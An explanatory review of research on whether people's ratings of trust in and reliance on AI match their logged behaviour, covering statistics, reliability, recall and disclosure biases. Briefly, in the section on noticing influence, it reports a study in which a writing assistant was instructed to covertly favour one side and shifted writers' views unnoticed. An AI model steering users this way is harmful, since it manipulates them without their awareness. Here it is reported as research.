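
$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

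where *r* is the correlation and the arcsine is in radians. For *r* = .15 the arcsine is 0.151, so the proportion is 0.5 + 0.048, or about 55%. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. For *r* = .40 the proportion is 63%.

The same formula gives the chance that, of two people picked at random, the one with the higher rating also relied on the AI more. A third use of ratings might be to find the people who rely on AI most, so the last column of the table shows how many people in the top quarter for ratings are also in the top quarter for behaviour.

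| Correlation | Upper half on ratings who are also in the upper half on behaviour | Top quarter on ratings who are also in the top quarter on behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% |
| .15 | 55% | 31% |
| .40 | 63% | 43% |
| .70 | 75% | 60% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

A hospital that wants to give extra training to the 50 of its 200 doctors who rely most on an AI system might choose the 50 with the highest self-ratings. If the correlation between ratings and behaviour were .15, about 16 of the doctors chosen would be among the 50 who rely on it most, compared with 12 or 13 if the hospital chose at random. At .40, the number would rise to about 21, but more than half of the places would still go to the wrong doctors.

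These percentages are approximations, because real ratings come in steps and people often cluster at one end of the scale. They also don't apply directly to a yes-or-no outcome, such as the single switch in the health-advice study. If about half of the 146 people in that study switched, a correlation of .35 would mean that a randomly chosen switcher had a higher trust score than a randomly chosen non-switcher about 70% of the time.

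A weak correlation shows how much error a researcher would introduce by using the rating in place of the behaviour, but it doesn't prove that people answered inaccurately.

### Ranking people and reporting the right amount

A correlation shows whether people with higher ratings also tend to score higher on behaviour, but not whether they report the right amount. Suppose four people each disagree with an AI ten times and are then asked how many times they switched to its answer. The table shows two sets of reports they might give.

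| | Actual switches | First set of reports | Second set of reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Person B | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Person C | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Person D | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Average | 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Correlation with actual switches | | 1 | 0 |

In the first set, everyone reports half of their switches. The correlation is perfect, so a researcher could use the reports to find the person who relied on the AI most, but would underestimate the group's reliance by half. In the second set, the average is exactly right but the correlation is zero, so the reports would give a good estimate for the group without showing which members relied on the AI more.

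To check amounts, a researcher needs the average error as well as the correlation. The average error is −2.5 switches in the first set and 0 in the second. Because errors in opposite directions cancel out, the researcher should also average their sizes, ignoring the signs. This average is 2.5 switches in the first set and 2 in the second, so the second set is slightly more accurate by this measure, even though it is useless for ranking people.

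An ordinary rating can't be checked against a log in this way, because it doesn't ask for a quantity that the log also contains, such as a number of switches. Trust scores have the same limitation. Students in Jones and colleagues' experiment rated the consistently wrong assistant at 2.5 out of 7, but there is no rule for converting that score into how often they should have followed it. Across the advisors in that research, ratings did mostly track how much people relied on them, so the ratings were reasonably good for ranking advisors. They were of little use for predicting how often people would follow any one advisor.

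Putting both measures on the same scale does not necessarily solve the problem. Ren converted each student's rating and behaviour into standardised scores, which show how far a person is above or below the average, and subtracted one from the other. The result was negative for students who had simply consulted ChatGPT, and Ren concluded that they tended to underestimate their reliance. But standardising removes the averages, which are exactly what the conclusion depends on. If every student reported half of their true reliance, the differences would still average zero across the whole sample. The method can show that one group reported less than another relative to what it did, but not that either group reported too little. (With two groups of equal size, the two averages should also cancel out. Ren's are −0.22 and −0.02, which is another reason to treat the figures cautiously.)

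The difference between ranking and amount also matters when researchers compare systems. Patton and Wickens separately analysed experiments that varied the automation's accuracy, and found that greater accuracy raised both trust and dependence, but raised trust ratings twice as fast. The exact ratio depends on how one compares questionnaire points with a percentage of decisions, and there is no single correct way to do that. A team that saw trust ratings jump after improving its system could correctly expect people to rely on it more, but overestimate the increase by a factor of two.

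## Why accurate answers can still correlate weakly with behaviour

Weak correlations between self-ratings and behaviour are also common outside research on AI. Dang, King and Inzlicht (2020), in *Why Are Self-Report and Behavioral Measures Weakly Correlated?*, cite average correlations of 0 to .20 between people's descriptions of themselves and their task results for self-control, emotional intelligence, empathy, risk preference and creativity. Correlations this low can arise even when everyone answers accurately, so they do not by themselves show that people describe themselves badly.

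### Noise in both measures

Someone who tends to follow wrong advice half the time might, by luck, follow it once or three times in four decisions. Random error of this kind, in either measure, lowers the correlation between them:

$$\text{observed correlation} = \text{true correlation} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability of measure 1} \times \text{reliability of measure 2}}$$

Suppose a rating and reliance would correlate at .60 if neither measure contained random error. If the rating has a measurement reliability of .90 and the behavioural measure has one of .50, the observed correlation will be .60 × √(.90 × .50), or about .40, even if nobody misreports their reliance.

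If we apply the formula in reverse with the same two reliabilities, the average correlation of .15 in Patton's review would imply a true correlation of only about .22. Noise can therefore make a fairly strong relationship look modest, but it probably can't fully explain a correlation near zero. The reverse calculation also assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. If people rate a piece of advice just after deciding whether to follow it, a passing mood could affect both the rating and the decision, and the correction would then overstate the true correlation.

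Much of the noise comes from having too few decisions. Suppose people follow wrong advice half the time on average, and their true rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If all the decisions are equally hard, chance alone gives these results:

| Decisions per person | Reliability of the behavioural measure | Expected correlation with a rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .16 | .23 |
| 4 | .43 | .37 |
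| 16 | .75 | .49 |
| 50 | .90 | .54 |

The last column again assumes a true correlation of .60 and a rating with a reliability of .90. The used-car experiment, with its four pieces of wrong advice, corresponds to the second row. In an experiment with a single decision, the observed correlation would be only .23, despite the true correlation of .60.

Studies of AI advice seldom report how reliable their behavioural measures are, but *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* reports a Cronbach's alpha of .85 for the weights that 50 people gave to an adviser's estimates. People who moved far towards the advice on one question therefore tended to do so on others.

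In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023), participants prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens by working through rules about symptoms. An AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time. The researchers measured over-reliance as the share of the AI's wrong or second-best recommendations that a participant's answers matched. In the second of two experiments, participants worked for 20 minutes, and their over-reliance in the first ten minutes clearly predicted their over-reliance in the last ten.

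By a rough calculation from the published test statistics, about two-thirds of participants stayed on the same side of the median. That would give a reliability of about .5 for ten minutes of work and .7 for the full 20. Both figures may be slightly too high, because some of the consistency may come from participants having received different kinds of assistance. They also don't show whether the same people would over-rely a month later.

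### The reliability paradox

A task can be excellent for experiments and poor for ranking people. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, trace the problem to two meanings of "reliable". Experimenters call an effect reliable if it appears every time they look for it, which is easiest when everyone reacts in much the same way. Researchers who study differences between people call a measure reliable if it ranks them consistently, which requires people to react differently. In its simplest form, measurement reliability is

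$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\text{variance between people}}{\text{variance between people} + \text{error variance}}$$

The Stroop task is the standard example. People name the colour of a printed word, and nearly all of them are slower when the word RED appears in green. One large replication project reproduced the effect in every attempt. But because nearly everyone slows down by a similar amount, small random errors can easily change how people rank. Hedge and colleagues had students complete seven well-established tasks of this kind twice, three weeks apart, and found that robust effects did not guarantee consistent rankings. Some of the tasks had more than 700 trials, so a large number of trials does not always make rankings consistent.

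Suppose two experiments test a warning that reduces people's reliance on an AI by 3 points, on a measure with an error variance of 4. The variance between people is 16 in the first experiment but only 1 in the second, because the researchers in the second chose their questions so carefully.

The second experiment is better at detecting the warning's effect, because three points is 1.34 standard deviations there and only 0.67 in the first. But the reliability of the behavioural measure is .80 in the first experiment and .20 in the second. If the true correlation between behaviour and a rating is .60, and the rating's reliability is .90, researchers will observe a correlation of about .51 in the first experiment and .25 in the second.

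Researchers who study AI advice have similar reasons to make people react alike. Jones and colleagues wanted hard questions that people felt unsure about, so that there would be something to discuss with the assistant. When they tested their 30 questions on 90 students, average accuracy was 47%, slightly worse than guessing. Such questions are good for comparing assistants, but they may leave fewer students who can do without advice, and so reduce the differences between students that a rating could reflect.

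It isn't clear how much the paradox affects measures of reliance. Many of the tasks that Hedge and colleagues studied score people on the difference between two conditions, and such differences tend to be noisy. A switch fraction isn't a difference between conditions, and the consistency in Swaroop and colleagues' experiment suggests that at least some reliance tasks can rank people moderately well.

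### Too little variation

The correlation can also be weak because people behave alike. If an AI is right on 19 of 20 decisions, most sensible people will follow nearly all of its advice, and they may all follow it 18 to 20 times. It will then be hard to distinguish someone who trusts the AI completely from someone who trusts it a fair amount. Researchers could see who follows wrong advice on only one of the 20 decisions.

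The correlation can also be weak because the participants are too similar. Suppose trust and reliance correlate at .60 among the general public, and a researcher recruits only enthusiastic users, whose trust varies half as much. If the relationship is otherwise the same, the correlation among them will be about .35. Because of this problem, Goodhew and Edwards (2024) included people with clinical conditions in *A meta-analysis on the relationship between subjective cognitive failures*, their review of everyday lapses of attention and memory. Leaving them out could have removed many of the people with the most lapses.

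### A general question and a specific task

Dang and colleagues argue that noise is only part of the explanation. Some behavioural measures are reliable and still correlate weakly with questionnaires, and correcting for noise doesn't always help. *Do Rating and Task Measures of Control Abilities Assess the Same Thing?* reaches a similar conclusion about self-control and attributes the weak correlation mainly to ratings and tasks assessing different aspects of it.

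According to Dang and colleagues, the two methods involve different responses in three ways:

- A task puts people in one unusual, tightly structured situation, whereas a questionnaire usually asks about many situations in ordinary life.
- A task records performance, such as speed or accuracy, whereas a questionnaire records people's perception of their performance.
- A task encourages people to do their best, whereas a questionnaire asks what they usually do.

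Research on people with "dark" traits such as narcissism and psychopathy illustrates the difference between what people can do and what they are inclined to do. These traits were strongly related to how empathetic people said they were, but not to their scores on reliable tests of empathy. Such people may be able to empathise but not inclined to.

This argument applies best to broad questionnaires about reliance on AI. An accountant who uses AI for letters and spreadsheets all week might truthfully report that it often influences their decisions, then check every AI answer in a half-hour experiment that pays for accuracy.

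Accurate answers can correlate weakly with behaviour simply because the two measures cover different periods. *Revisiting the relationship between impulsivity, apathy, and action control* found little relation between questionnaire scores and performance on a task in which people had to stop themselves from responding. Even a questionnaire limited to the previous four weeks covers far more behaviour than one laboratory session, which may reflect little more than how someone feels that day.

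Dang and colleagues' argument is a good defence of dependency scales and general trust scales, but it is much weaker for a direct question about reliance on a task the person has just finished. "How much did the AI influence your decisions?" refers to the 16 listings the person has just judged, so the answer and the behaviour concern the same situation, half hour and level of effort. The answer still depends on the person's own perception, but here any gap between perception and behaviour makes the report inaccurate.

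### Self-confidence, workload and time

Even with perfect measures, trust would correlate only moderately with reliance if other things also affected reliance. If reliance depended equally on three unrelated things, such as trust in the AI, doubt about one's own ability, and how busy one is, trust would correlate with it at 1/√3, or about .58. With the measurement reliabilities of .90 and .50 from earlier, the observed correlation would be .39. Research on attitudes in general has found similar or lower correlations with behaviour. *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures* cites one review in which they were rarely above .30, and another in which they averaged .38.

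Patton tested self-confidence and difficulty in three experiments in which people could choose whether to switch on an automated aid. Research in the 1990s had suggested that people use automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves, so Patton subtracted each person's self-confidence from their trust in the aid.

In the first experiment, about 150 students ran an imaginary warehouse. They had to dispatch each truck within three seconds of it filling up while matching package codes on the other half of the screen. The aid displayed "DISPATCH" when a truck was ready, and was right about 86% of the time. After trying the task with and without it, students chose whether to turn it on for one easy block and one hard block.

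Students who never chose the aid trusted it less than the others, but those who chose it once trusted it about as much as those who chose it twice. Self-confidence was more informative because it fell from each group to the next. Harder codes made students less accurate at both jobs but did not significantly change how often they used the aid. This may be because the harder codes barely lowered their confidence. Students gave their ratings after making their choices, so the choices could have influenced the ratings.

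The second experiment had 50 people look for one hostile ship among 5, 10, 15 or 20. The hostile ship either chased the participant's ship or copied its movements, and the aid highlighted suspects. Participants identified the hostile ship correctly 26% of the time without the aid and 43% with it. Their use of the aid correlated at .25 with trust and .27 with trust minus self-confidence. With so few people, either result could be due to chance. People who did worse without the aid did not use it more often (correlation .007).

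For the third experiment, Patton analysed 86 people who did the same task with 15 ships and either 2 or 28. Use of the aid rose from 45% with 2 ships to 78% with 15 and 83% with 28. Across all the blocks in which people had a choice, these were the correlations with use:

| Rating | Correlation with using the aid |
|---|---|
| Trust | .12 |
| Self-confidence | −.28 |
| Trust minus self-confidence | .32 |

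The combined measure's advantage was not consistent. With 28 ships, trust alone predicted use slightly better (.31 against .28), although Patton warns that nearly everyone was using the aid at that point, which restricted the range. With 2 ships, the combined measure barely predicted use. The overall figures also mix easy and hard blocks, so they partly reflect people becoming less confident and using the aid more when there were more ships.

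Subtracting one rating from another also combines the random error of both. If two equally variable ratings each have a reliability of .80 and correlate at .50, their difference has a reliability of only .60. Patton tried to avoid this by asking people directly whether they or the automation were better at the task. Those answers correlated with use at .24, compared with .32 for the difference between ratings. Even a correlation of .32 leaves about 90% of the variation in use unexplained.

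Switching on an aid is also different from accepting advice that is already on the screen. Patton cites a 2019 experiment by Wiczorek and Meyer in which the automation was always present, and trust affected reliance but self-confidence did not. But *Annie, Are You Okay?* cites a study of AI advice in which people who overestimated their own performance relied too little on an accurate AI. Self-confidence probably affects reliance on AI advice, but Patton's figures can't show how much.

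*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* cites several studies that associate harder tasks with more over-reliance on AI. Swaroop and colleagues tested time pressure by randomly assigning some of the 316 participants in their second experiment to see timers, including one that recommended spending 60 seconds on each case. When the AI's recommendation appeared at the start, people with timers over-relied on it more than people without them. Their first experiment switched the timers on and off for the same people and found no significant increase, apparently because people kept hurrying after the timers were removed.

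People who doubt an AI may still follow it under a deadline, so a low trust rating can be accurate without matching their behaviour. But a nurse who accepts every recommendation because the ward is short-staffed has still relied on the AI, and an accurate answer to "How much did you rely on it?" would be high. Self-confidence and workload can therefore help explain why trust predicts reliance poorly, but not why people would report their reliance inaccurately.

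### When questionnaires predict better

Questionnaires can measure a trait better than behavioural tasks do. *Simple questionnaires outperform behavioral tasks to measure socio-emotional skills in students* (Boon-Falleur, Bouguen and colleagues, 2022) reports a study of 3,997 pupils at 97 French middle schools. The researchers measured self-control and perseverance in three ways. Pupils rated themselves, a teacher rated each pupil, and pupils did a nine-minute task in which they could solve simple sums or watch entertaining videos. Before analysing the data, the researchers asked 114 academics which method would be best, and 65% chose the task.

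The researchers then combined school records of lateness, absence and punishments into one discipline score and compared each measure with it. Teachers' ratings correlated with the score at .40 to .47, pupils' own ratings at .13 to .27, and the task at .15. Teachers' ratings also predicted grades best. They predicted changes in discipline and grades the following year too, which the researchers checked because teachers might simply have known who was often in trouble.

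Pupils' results on the task correlated at .41 to .51 from one year to the next, about the same as for the questionnaires, so noise over time doesn't explain the task's poor performance. Nine minutes of sums may be too narrow a sample of a pupil's behaviour at school. An experiment with 16 used-car listings could be an equally poor guide to how someone uses AI at work. If so, a weak correlation between self-reports and the experiment would be no reason to prefer the experiment.

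The study supports asking teachers more strongly than it supports asking pupils. Pupils' own ratings did only slightly better than the task, and not on every scale. Their ratings did better on time spent on homework, but pupils reported that time themselves, so a wish to look good could have raised both their ratings and the time they reported. For AI, the nearest equivalent to the teacher would be a colleague or supervisor who regularly sees how someone uses it.

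A questionnaire can be consistent without being valid. *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false* (2025) tested eight questions about how well people keep track of their own thinking. The questions had an alpha of .86, but people who rated themselves higher were worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones on a reasoning test. Correcting for noise would not change the sign of this negative correlation.

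### Separating the explanations

More decisions per person would reduce the noise. Dang and colleagues also recommend statistical models that separate stable differences between people from variation between trials. Researchers could vary how hard the decisions are and how often the AI is right, so that people have reason to behave differently. They could also measure self-confidence and workload alongside trust, preferably before people decide.

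Repeating the whole procedure on another day would give the measurement reliabilities that the attenuation formula needs. Karvelis, Hauke and colleagues (2024) did this for advice taking, with two weeks between sessions, in *Test-retest reliability of behavioral and computational measures of advice taking under volatility*. No comparable published test seems to have had the same people both rate their reliance on an AI and make decisions with it, so it is unclear how much of the weak correlation in AI research is due to noise. Researchers also haven't tested, for AI reliance, the idea that experiments capture people's best efforts while questionnaires capture their habits. To do so, they would need records of the same people using AI at work and in the laboratory.

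A simpler experiment would give good evidence of whether people answer direct questions about reliance accurately. People could make 50 or more decisions, answering each before and after seeing the answer of an AI that is often wrong, and then report how many times they switched to the AI's answer. Noise could explain little of any gap between the reports and the log because there would be so many decisions, and mismatch could explain little because the question would ask about exactly what the log records. If the reports still didn't match the log, misreporting would be the most likely explanation.

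## Why people misreport how much they relied on AI

Suppose someone in such an experiment switches to the AI's answer in 20 of 50 decisions but reports only 12 switches. The log shows that the report is eight short, but not why. The person may not have noticed that the AI had changed their mind, or may have forgotten some switches by the end. They may have left out switches they thought didn't count, such as those between two answers that seemed equally likely. Or they may have remembered all 20 but not wanted to admit to that many. The cause matters because asking sooner would reduce forgetting but wouldn't make people more willing to admit how often they switched.

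### Noticing the influence

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the causes of their own judgements. In one experiment, shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers tended to choose the one furthest to the right. None gave its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that position had influenced them when the experimenters suggested it.

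Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain their judgements using beliefs about what usually affects such judgements. Shoppers, for example, believe that the quality of stockings affects their choice and that the stockings' position doesn't. Such an explanation may well be right, but an onlooker with the same beliefs could have given it too.

Other psychologists objected that the test was unfair. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller pointed out in 1978 that researchers often discover such causes by comparing groups, while each participant has experienced only one of the conditions being compared. The most influential reply came from Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980). They argued that people can accurately report what they were paying attention to if asked at the time or soon afterwards, but that reports become unreliable when people have to explain causes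 or describe things they never attended to.

On Ericsson and Simon's view, it is reasonable to ask people, "Did you read the AI's verdict before you decided?" The question "How much did the AI influence your decisions?" is much harder to answer, because people have to work out what they would have decided without the AI.

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, gave participants a version of the trolley problem, a philosophical puzzle about whether to sacrifice one person to save five. Before judging, each participant read a randomly assigned argument by ChatGPT for or against the sacrifice. The arguments clearly affected people's judgements, but 80% of participants said that they would have judged the same way without the advice.

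The 80% figure alone is not evidence of misreporting. If the advice changed the minds of 10 in every 100 participants about the sacrifice, the other 90 could truthfully say that it made no difference.

Comparing the two groups gives better evidence. Because people were assigned at random, both groups should have made similar judgements without advice, so accurate reports of what they would have decided alone should also have been similar. Instead, people who had read an argument for the sacrifice were more likely than the other group to say that they would have approved of it anyway. When people knew that the advice came from ChatGPT, its effect on these reports was about as large as its effect on their actual judgements, so the people who said that it had swayed them were apparently not the ones whose judgements it had changed.

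This result comes from the 767 participants, out of 1,851, who could later identify both the adviser and the advice, so it describes people who were paying attention. Some may have noticed the influence but wanted to seem independent, so the result doesn't prove that they failed to notice it. Most of them (79%) rated themselves more ethical than the other participants, and only 67% thought the others would have judged the same way without advice.

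People may also be wrong about which AI influenced them most. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), 120 people estimated what percentage of dots in a cloud were moving from left to right. They worked for 30 rounds with each of three algorithms, one that was always right, one that overestimated, and one that made large random errors. In each round, people gave their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's, so the researchers could see whether working with an algorithm gradually changed their unaided judgement.

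The biased algorithm moved people's estimates about two percentage points towards its error, while the accurate one reduced their average error by about one and a half points. Glickman and Sharot converted these changes to a common scale in two ways and found them equal both times, yet participants rated the accurate algorithm as more influential. Nisbett and Wilson's theory could explain this if people assume that only good advice influences them.

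Participants' ratings may instead have been accurate about something the researchers didn't measure. In every round, participants decided how much weight the algorithm's answer should have in a joint estimate. They may have given more weight to the accurate algorithm and thought of that weight as its influence.

Influence may be harder to notice in writing, where an AI can suggest an idea as well as an answer. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) asked people to write about whether social media is good for society. The researchers gave them an AI assistant instructed to favour one side, which offered to continue their sentences whenever they paused for about two seconds. Immediately afterwards, 19 writers watched a replay of their session and talked an interviewer through it. They had not noticed the assistant's influence, and they felt fully in control because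 they could always edit the text.

An AI assistant can influence a text even when the writer is free to edit it. Bhat and colleagues analysed logs of 1,291 writing sessions and found that people were much more likely to write about a topic if the assistant had suggested it. This remained true after the researchers accounted for the text that people had directly accepted. A writer who rejects a suggested sentence about loneliness and then writes their own paragraph about loneliness could honestly report that they hadn't used the suggestion.

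The logs don't prove that the assistant caused all of this, because it based its suggestions on what people had already typed, and some people might have written about the same topic anyway. The interviews and the log analysis also address different questions, so they can't show how much any one writer underestimated the assistant's influence.

Researchers may be able to help people notice how much they rely on AI. Ren's three short questions before each final answer may have done this, but inconsistencies in Ren's figures leave it uncertain.

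### Remembering it

The best evidence on memory comes from research on phones and social media, where software can record what people do. Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies*, preregistered most of their analyses and included 47 studies and datasets that measured people's use of digital media with both logs and self-reports. The main analysis combined 66 correlations between the two measures and found an average of .38 (95% confidence interval .33 to .42). By the calculation used earlier for trust ratings, about 62% of the people in the upper half for reported use would also be in the upper half for logged use.

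People were also bad at reporting amounts. Parry and colleagues found 49 comparisons of a group's average reported amount with its logged average. Only three of the reported averages were within 5% of the logged ones, even though individual errors can cancel out in an average.

The errors went in both directions, with 23 groups overreporting their use and 23 underreporting it. Overall, reported use was 21% higher than logged use, but the confidence interval ran from 6% lower to 54% higher. Researchers therefore can't correct a survey by assuming that everyone overreports or that everyone underreports.

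People's self-reports can rank them well by how much they use something, even when the reported amounts are wrong. In an extreme case from the review, a small study of 45 participants, people reported an average of 73 minutes of use, compared with 4 minutes in the logs, but the correlation between the two measures was .87.

Parry and colleagues explain that media use is hard to recall because people do it often, in short bursts, and while doing other things, so individual occasions don't stand out. Everyday chatbot use is similar. Someone who asks for a synonym, a recipe and a line of code between meetings is unlikely to remember each request at the end of the week. Poor recall probably distorts answers to general questions about how often AI influences someone's decisions more than answers about a task the person has just finished.

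Scales of "problematic" media use, which resemble AI dependency scales, had a correlation of only .25 with logged use. This is partly because they measure problems rather than amount of use, and a person can use a phone for hours without feeling that it causes problems. The logs are also imperfect, since some software counts apps running in the background as active use.

People can estimate their time more accurately over a short, well-defined period. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 students at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay. Right afterwards, students who had worked without AI estimated that they had spent an average of 34.3 minutes, while the survey software had recorded 32.6. However, they knew the time limit, which made the estimate unusually easy.

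### Adding it up

Someone who remembers every decision still has to combine them into one answer, and the usual rating scale has no rule for doing this. Suppose a participant in the used-car experiment accepts the AI's verdict on ten listings without much thought, then overrules it on an eleventh after a long struggle. They may rate the AI's influence as low if they think of the struggle, or high if they think of how many verdicts they accepted.

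People who can't recall the details may answer from their overall impression of the AI. This could be another reason Glickman and Sharot's participants rated the accurate algorithm as the most influential. Ratings of influence would then partly reflect how good people think the AI is, so a more accurate AI could be rated more influential even if people followed it no more often.

Respondents and researchers may also disagree about what counts as using AI. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, the logs from the group of students allowed to use ChatGPT contained many messages such as "yes" and "sure", requests for synonyms, and off-topic questions. The researchers' software classified these as "other". Contractor and Reyes think students would probably not have regarded them as a distinct use of AI. A student could therefore reasonably leave them out of a survey answer and report less use than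 the log recorded.

Asking for a number instead of a rating makes it clearer what people should add up, but it may not make their answers much more accurate. Parry and colleagues found that estimates of use and questionnaire scales did not differ significantly in how closely they correlated with logs. Only six of the 66 correlations came from scales, so they could easily have missed a real difference.

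### Deciding what to disclose

People may change the answer they have in mind to make a better impression. Survey researchers call this social desirability bias, and *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a pervasive threat to data from surveys and experiments.

The bias can work in either direction. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026), a survey about using chatbots for emotional support, warns that some people may exaggerate their use because it seems normal, while others may hide it because of the stigma. Similarly, an employee might exaggerate their AI use to a manager who encourages it and understate it to a client who is paying for human work.

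Students seem more likely to understate their use. In *Underreporting of AI use* (2026), Yier Ling, Alex Kale and Alex Imas asked 338 university students about their own use of AI and then about their peers'. People may be franker about others because they have nothing to hide. According to the University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use?*, about 60% of students said they used AI, but they estimated that about 90% of their peers did. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, Imas says the median estimate for other students was four to five days a week, while the most common answer students gave about themselves was zero to one.

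Since the students are one another's peers, the two figures can't both be right. Without logs of how much anyone used AI, we can't tell which is wrong. KQED notes that students may underreport their own use, overestimate other people's, or both. They might overestimate because they remember friends they saw using ChatGPT in the library better than friends who wrote their essays alone.

The researchers then asked other undergraduates what might explain the gap. Students mostly mentioned shame and the fear of seeming unable to do the work. These answers make underreporting more plausible, but they are students' theories about why other people answered as they did. Nisbett and Wilson's argument is a reason not to treat them as direct evidence.

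In an online survey for *Secret Use of Large Language Model (LLM)* (2024), 112 of 180 AI users said they had kept their use secret from someone, but they told the researchers about it. A person who hides AI use from a teacher or colleague may still be willing to report it in an anonymous survey, so secrecy in daily life is weak evidence that survey answers are false.

A list experiment lets people disclose something without admitting it directly. One group reads several harmless statements, and another reads the same statements plus a sensitive one. Each person reports only how many of the statements are true of them. If the averages are 2.0 and 2.3, the sensitive statement is true of about 30% of people, although the researcher can't tell which people. Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, used this method with Vietnamese undergraduates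 and estimated a rate of cheating with AI almost three times the rate students admitted when asked directly.

The tripling is good evidence that direct questions about cheating miss a lot of it. But applying the same factor to ratings of reliance would be a mistake, because following an AI's advice in an experiment that offers it is not cheating, and participants have much less reason to hide it.

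People also can't report something they haven't recognised, even when asked indirectly. A researcher behind another indirect survey of cheating with AI told Maya L. Kapoor of UC Berkeley that its figures were conservative, partly because students could report cheating only if they realised that their use of AI was against the rules.

Contractor and Reyes's experiment provides a more direct test, because they had both logs and self-reports. Students in one group could use any AI tool while they studied and wrote, and each had a ChatGPT account already open on the computer. A language model later sorted their messages to ChatGPT by purpose. These are the shares of the group that used AI for three of the purposes:

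| Purpose | ChatGPT logs | Self-reports | Difference | Difference as a share of the logged figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining concepts | 56% | 46% | 10 points | 18% |
| Drafting text | 29% | 17% | 12 points | 41% |
| Editing text | 23% | 14% | 9 points | 39% |

The self-reports and the logs cover the same 35 minutes or less of work and almost the same students, since nearly all of them returned for the second session. But students answered the survey in that session, about a week after the work, so they may have forgotten some uses. The logs cover only the account that the researchers provided. Use of other tools can't explain why the self-reports are lower, because it would add to the self-reports but not to the logs.

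Forgetting, or mentioning only one's main uses, could account for much of the gap between students' reports and the logs. A student who asked ChatGPT for one sentence and six explanations counts as a drafter in the logs but might not think to tick that box. Relative to the logs, drafting and editing went unreported about twice as often as explaining. This is weak evidence that students were embarrassed about having ChatGPT write for them, because the gaps for all three uses are nearly the same in percentage points, and asking for an explanation is the respectable use.

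The software may also have misclassified some messages. For example, a student might count a request to improve a paragraph as editing, while the language model might label it as drafting. Because the table compares totals for the group, it doesn't show how many individuals reported too much or too little.

Embarrassment is also less likely here, though still possible, because the researchers had told these students that using AI was completely allowed. Students also admitted to things the researchers had forbidden. Access to AI raised rule-breaking on the first test by 9.6 percentage points according to students' own reports, but by 5.6 points according to the staff who were watching.

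An earlier survey by Contractor and Reyes gives some reason to trust self-reports. It asked students at the same college about their ordinary use of AI, ran from December 2024 to February 2025, and received 634 usable responses. In *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2026), 82.7% of students reported using AI during the semester. Among users, 85.1% said they used it to explain concepts and 79.1% to summarise texts. The tasks students reported were similar to those in logs of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and in ChatGPT logs from another American university.

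So many students admitted to using AI that they can't all have concealed it, and the similarity between their answers and the logs suggests that they didn't invent a respectable set of uses. But the logs came from other people, so we can't use them to check whether any student at the college answered accurately. Students could also have underreported their use without changing the order of the tasks, for example by reporting every use a third less often than it occurred. Something like this happened in the experiment, where explaining came first, drafting second and editing third in both the logs and the self-reports.

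A separate survey by the college's student newspaper found that 85.2% of respondents used AI in their classes. Contractor and Reyes take this as a sign that their figure doesn't depend much on how they designed their survey. The newspaper's result doesn't rule out social desirability bias, though, because students who would hide their AI use in one survey might also hide it in the other.

### Answers and behaviour that change because someone asked

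Asking people about AI could also change how they use it, which psychologists call the question-behaviour effect. For example, a participant who has just rated an AI's trustworthiness might check its next recommendation more carefully. This would be a serious problem for studies that compare ratings with behaviour.

In *Questioning trust in AI research*, Schrills, Franke and colleagues (2026) tested whether filling in a trust questionnaire changes how people use an AI. They had 149 people judge patterns in abstract figures with an AI's help. Some filled in the questionnaire before the first block of decisions and others before the second, and the questionnaire was either long or short. Neither its timing nor its length affected how often people agreed with the AI or how long they took.

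This is reassuring but not conclusive, because with about 75 people on each side of the comparison, the experiment would probably have detected a difference of half a standard deviation in behaviour but could easily have missed a smaller one. Schrills and colleagues also found that trust correlated only weakly with agreement with the AI, which depended more on how accurate the researchers had told people it was.

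People can also adjust a rating to fit what they have just done. In an Osaka University study, *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, Fu and Hanaki (2024) looked for a related problem in students' reports of what they had believed about sources of advice before starting a task. The students estimated how much of a news article a human had written, saw advice from ChatGPT or another source, and could then revise their estimate. The questionnaire about prior beliefs came after the task in the main experiment and before it in an additional experiment. The answers did not differ significantly between the two.

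If students had revised their beliefs to match their decisions, moving the questionnaire should have changed their answers. However, the two versions were used in experiments run at different times, so students weren't randomly assigned to one or the other. Fu and Hanaki think beliefs about AI's ability to detect AI-written text were changing over that period, which could have hidden an effect of moving the questionnaire.

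Both experiments asked people about trust or beliefs, not how much they had relied on the AI. A direct question about reliance might have a stronger effect, especially if asked after every decision, because people who have repeatedly reported following the AI might well think harder about the next decision.

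## Experiments in which ratings and behaviour give different answers

Designers of AI systems often want to know whether a change, such as adding explanations, makes people rely on a system more. A weak correlation between ratings and behaviour doesn't show whether the two would give the same answer. Suppose a warning lowers everyone's trust rating by one point and everyone's switch fraction by 10 percentage points. Either measure would show that the warning had an effect, even if the people with the highest ratings were not the ones who switched most. A friendlier chatbot could instead raise every rating by a point without changing any decisions, and the correlation among its users would stay the same.

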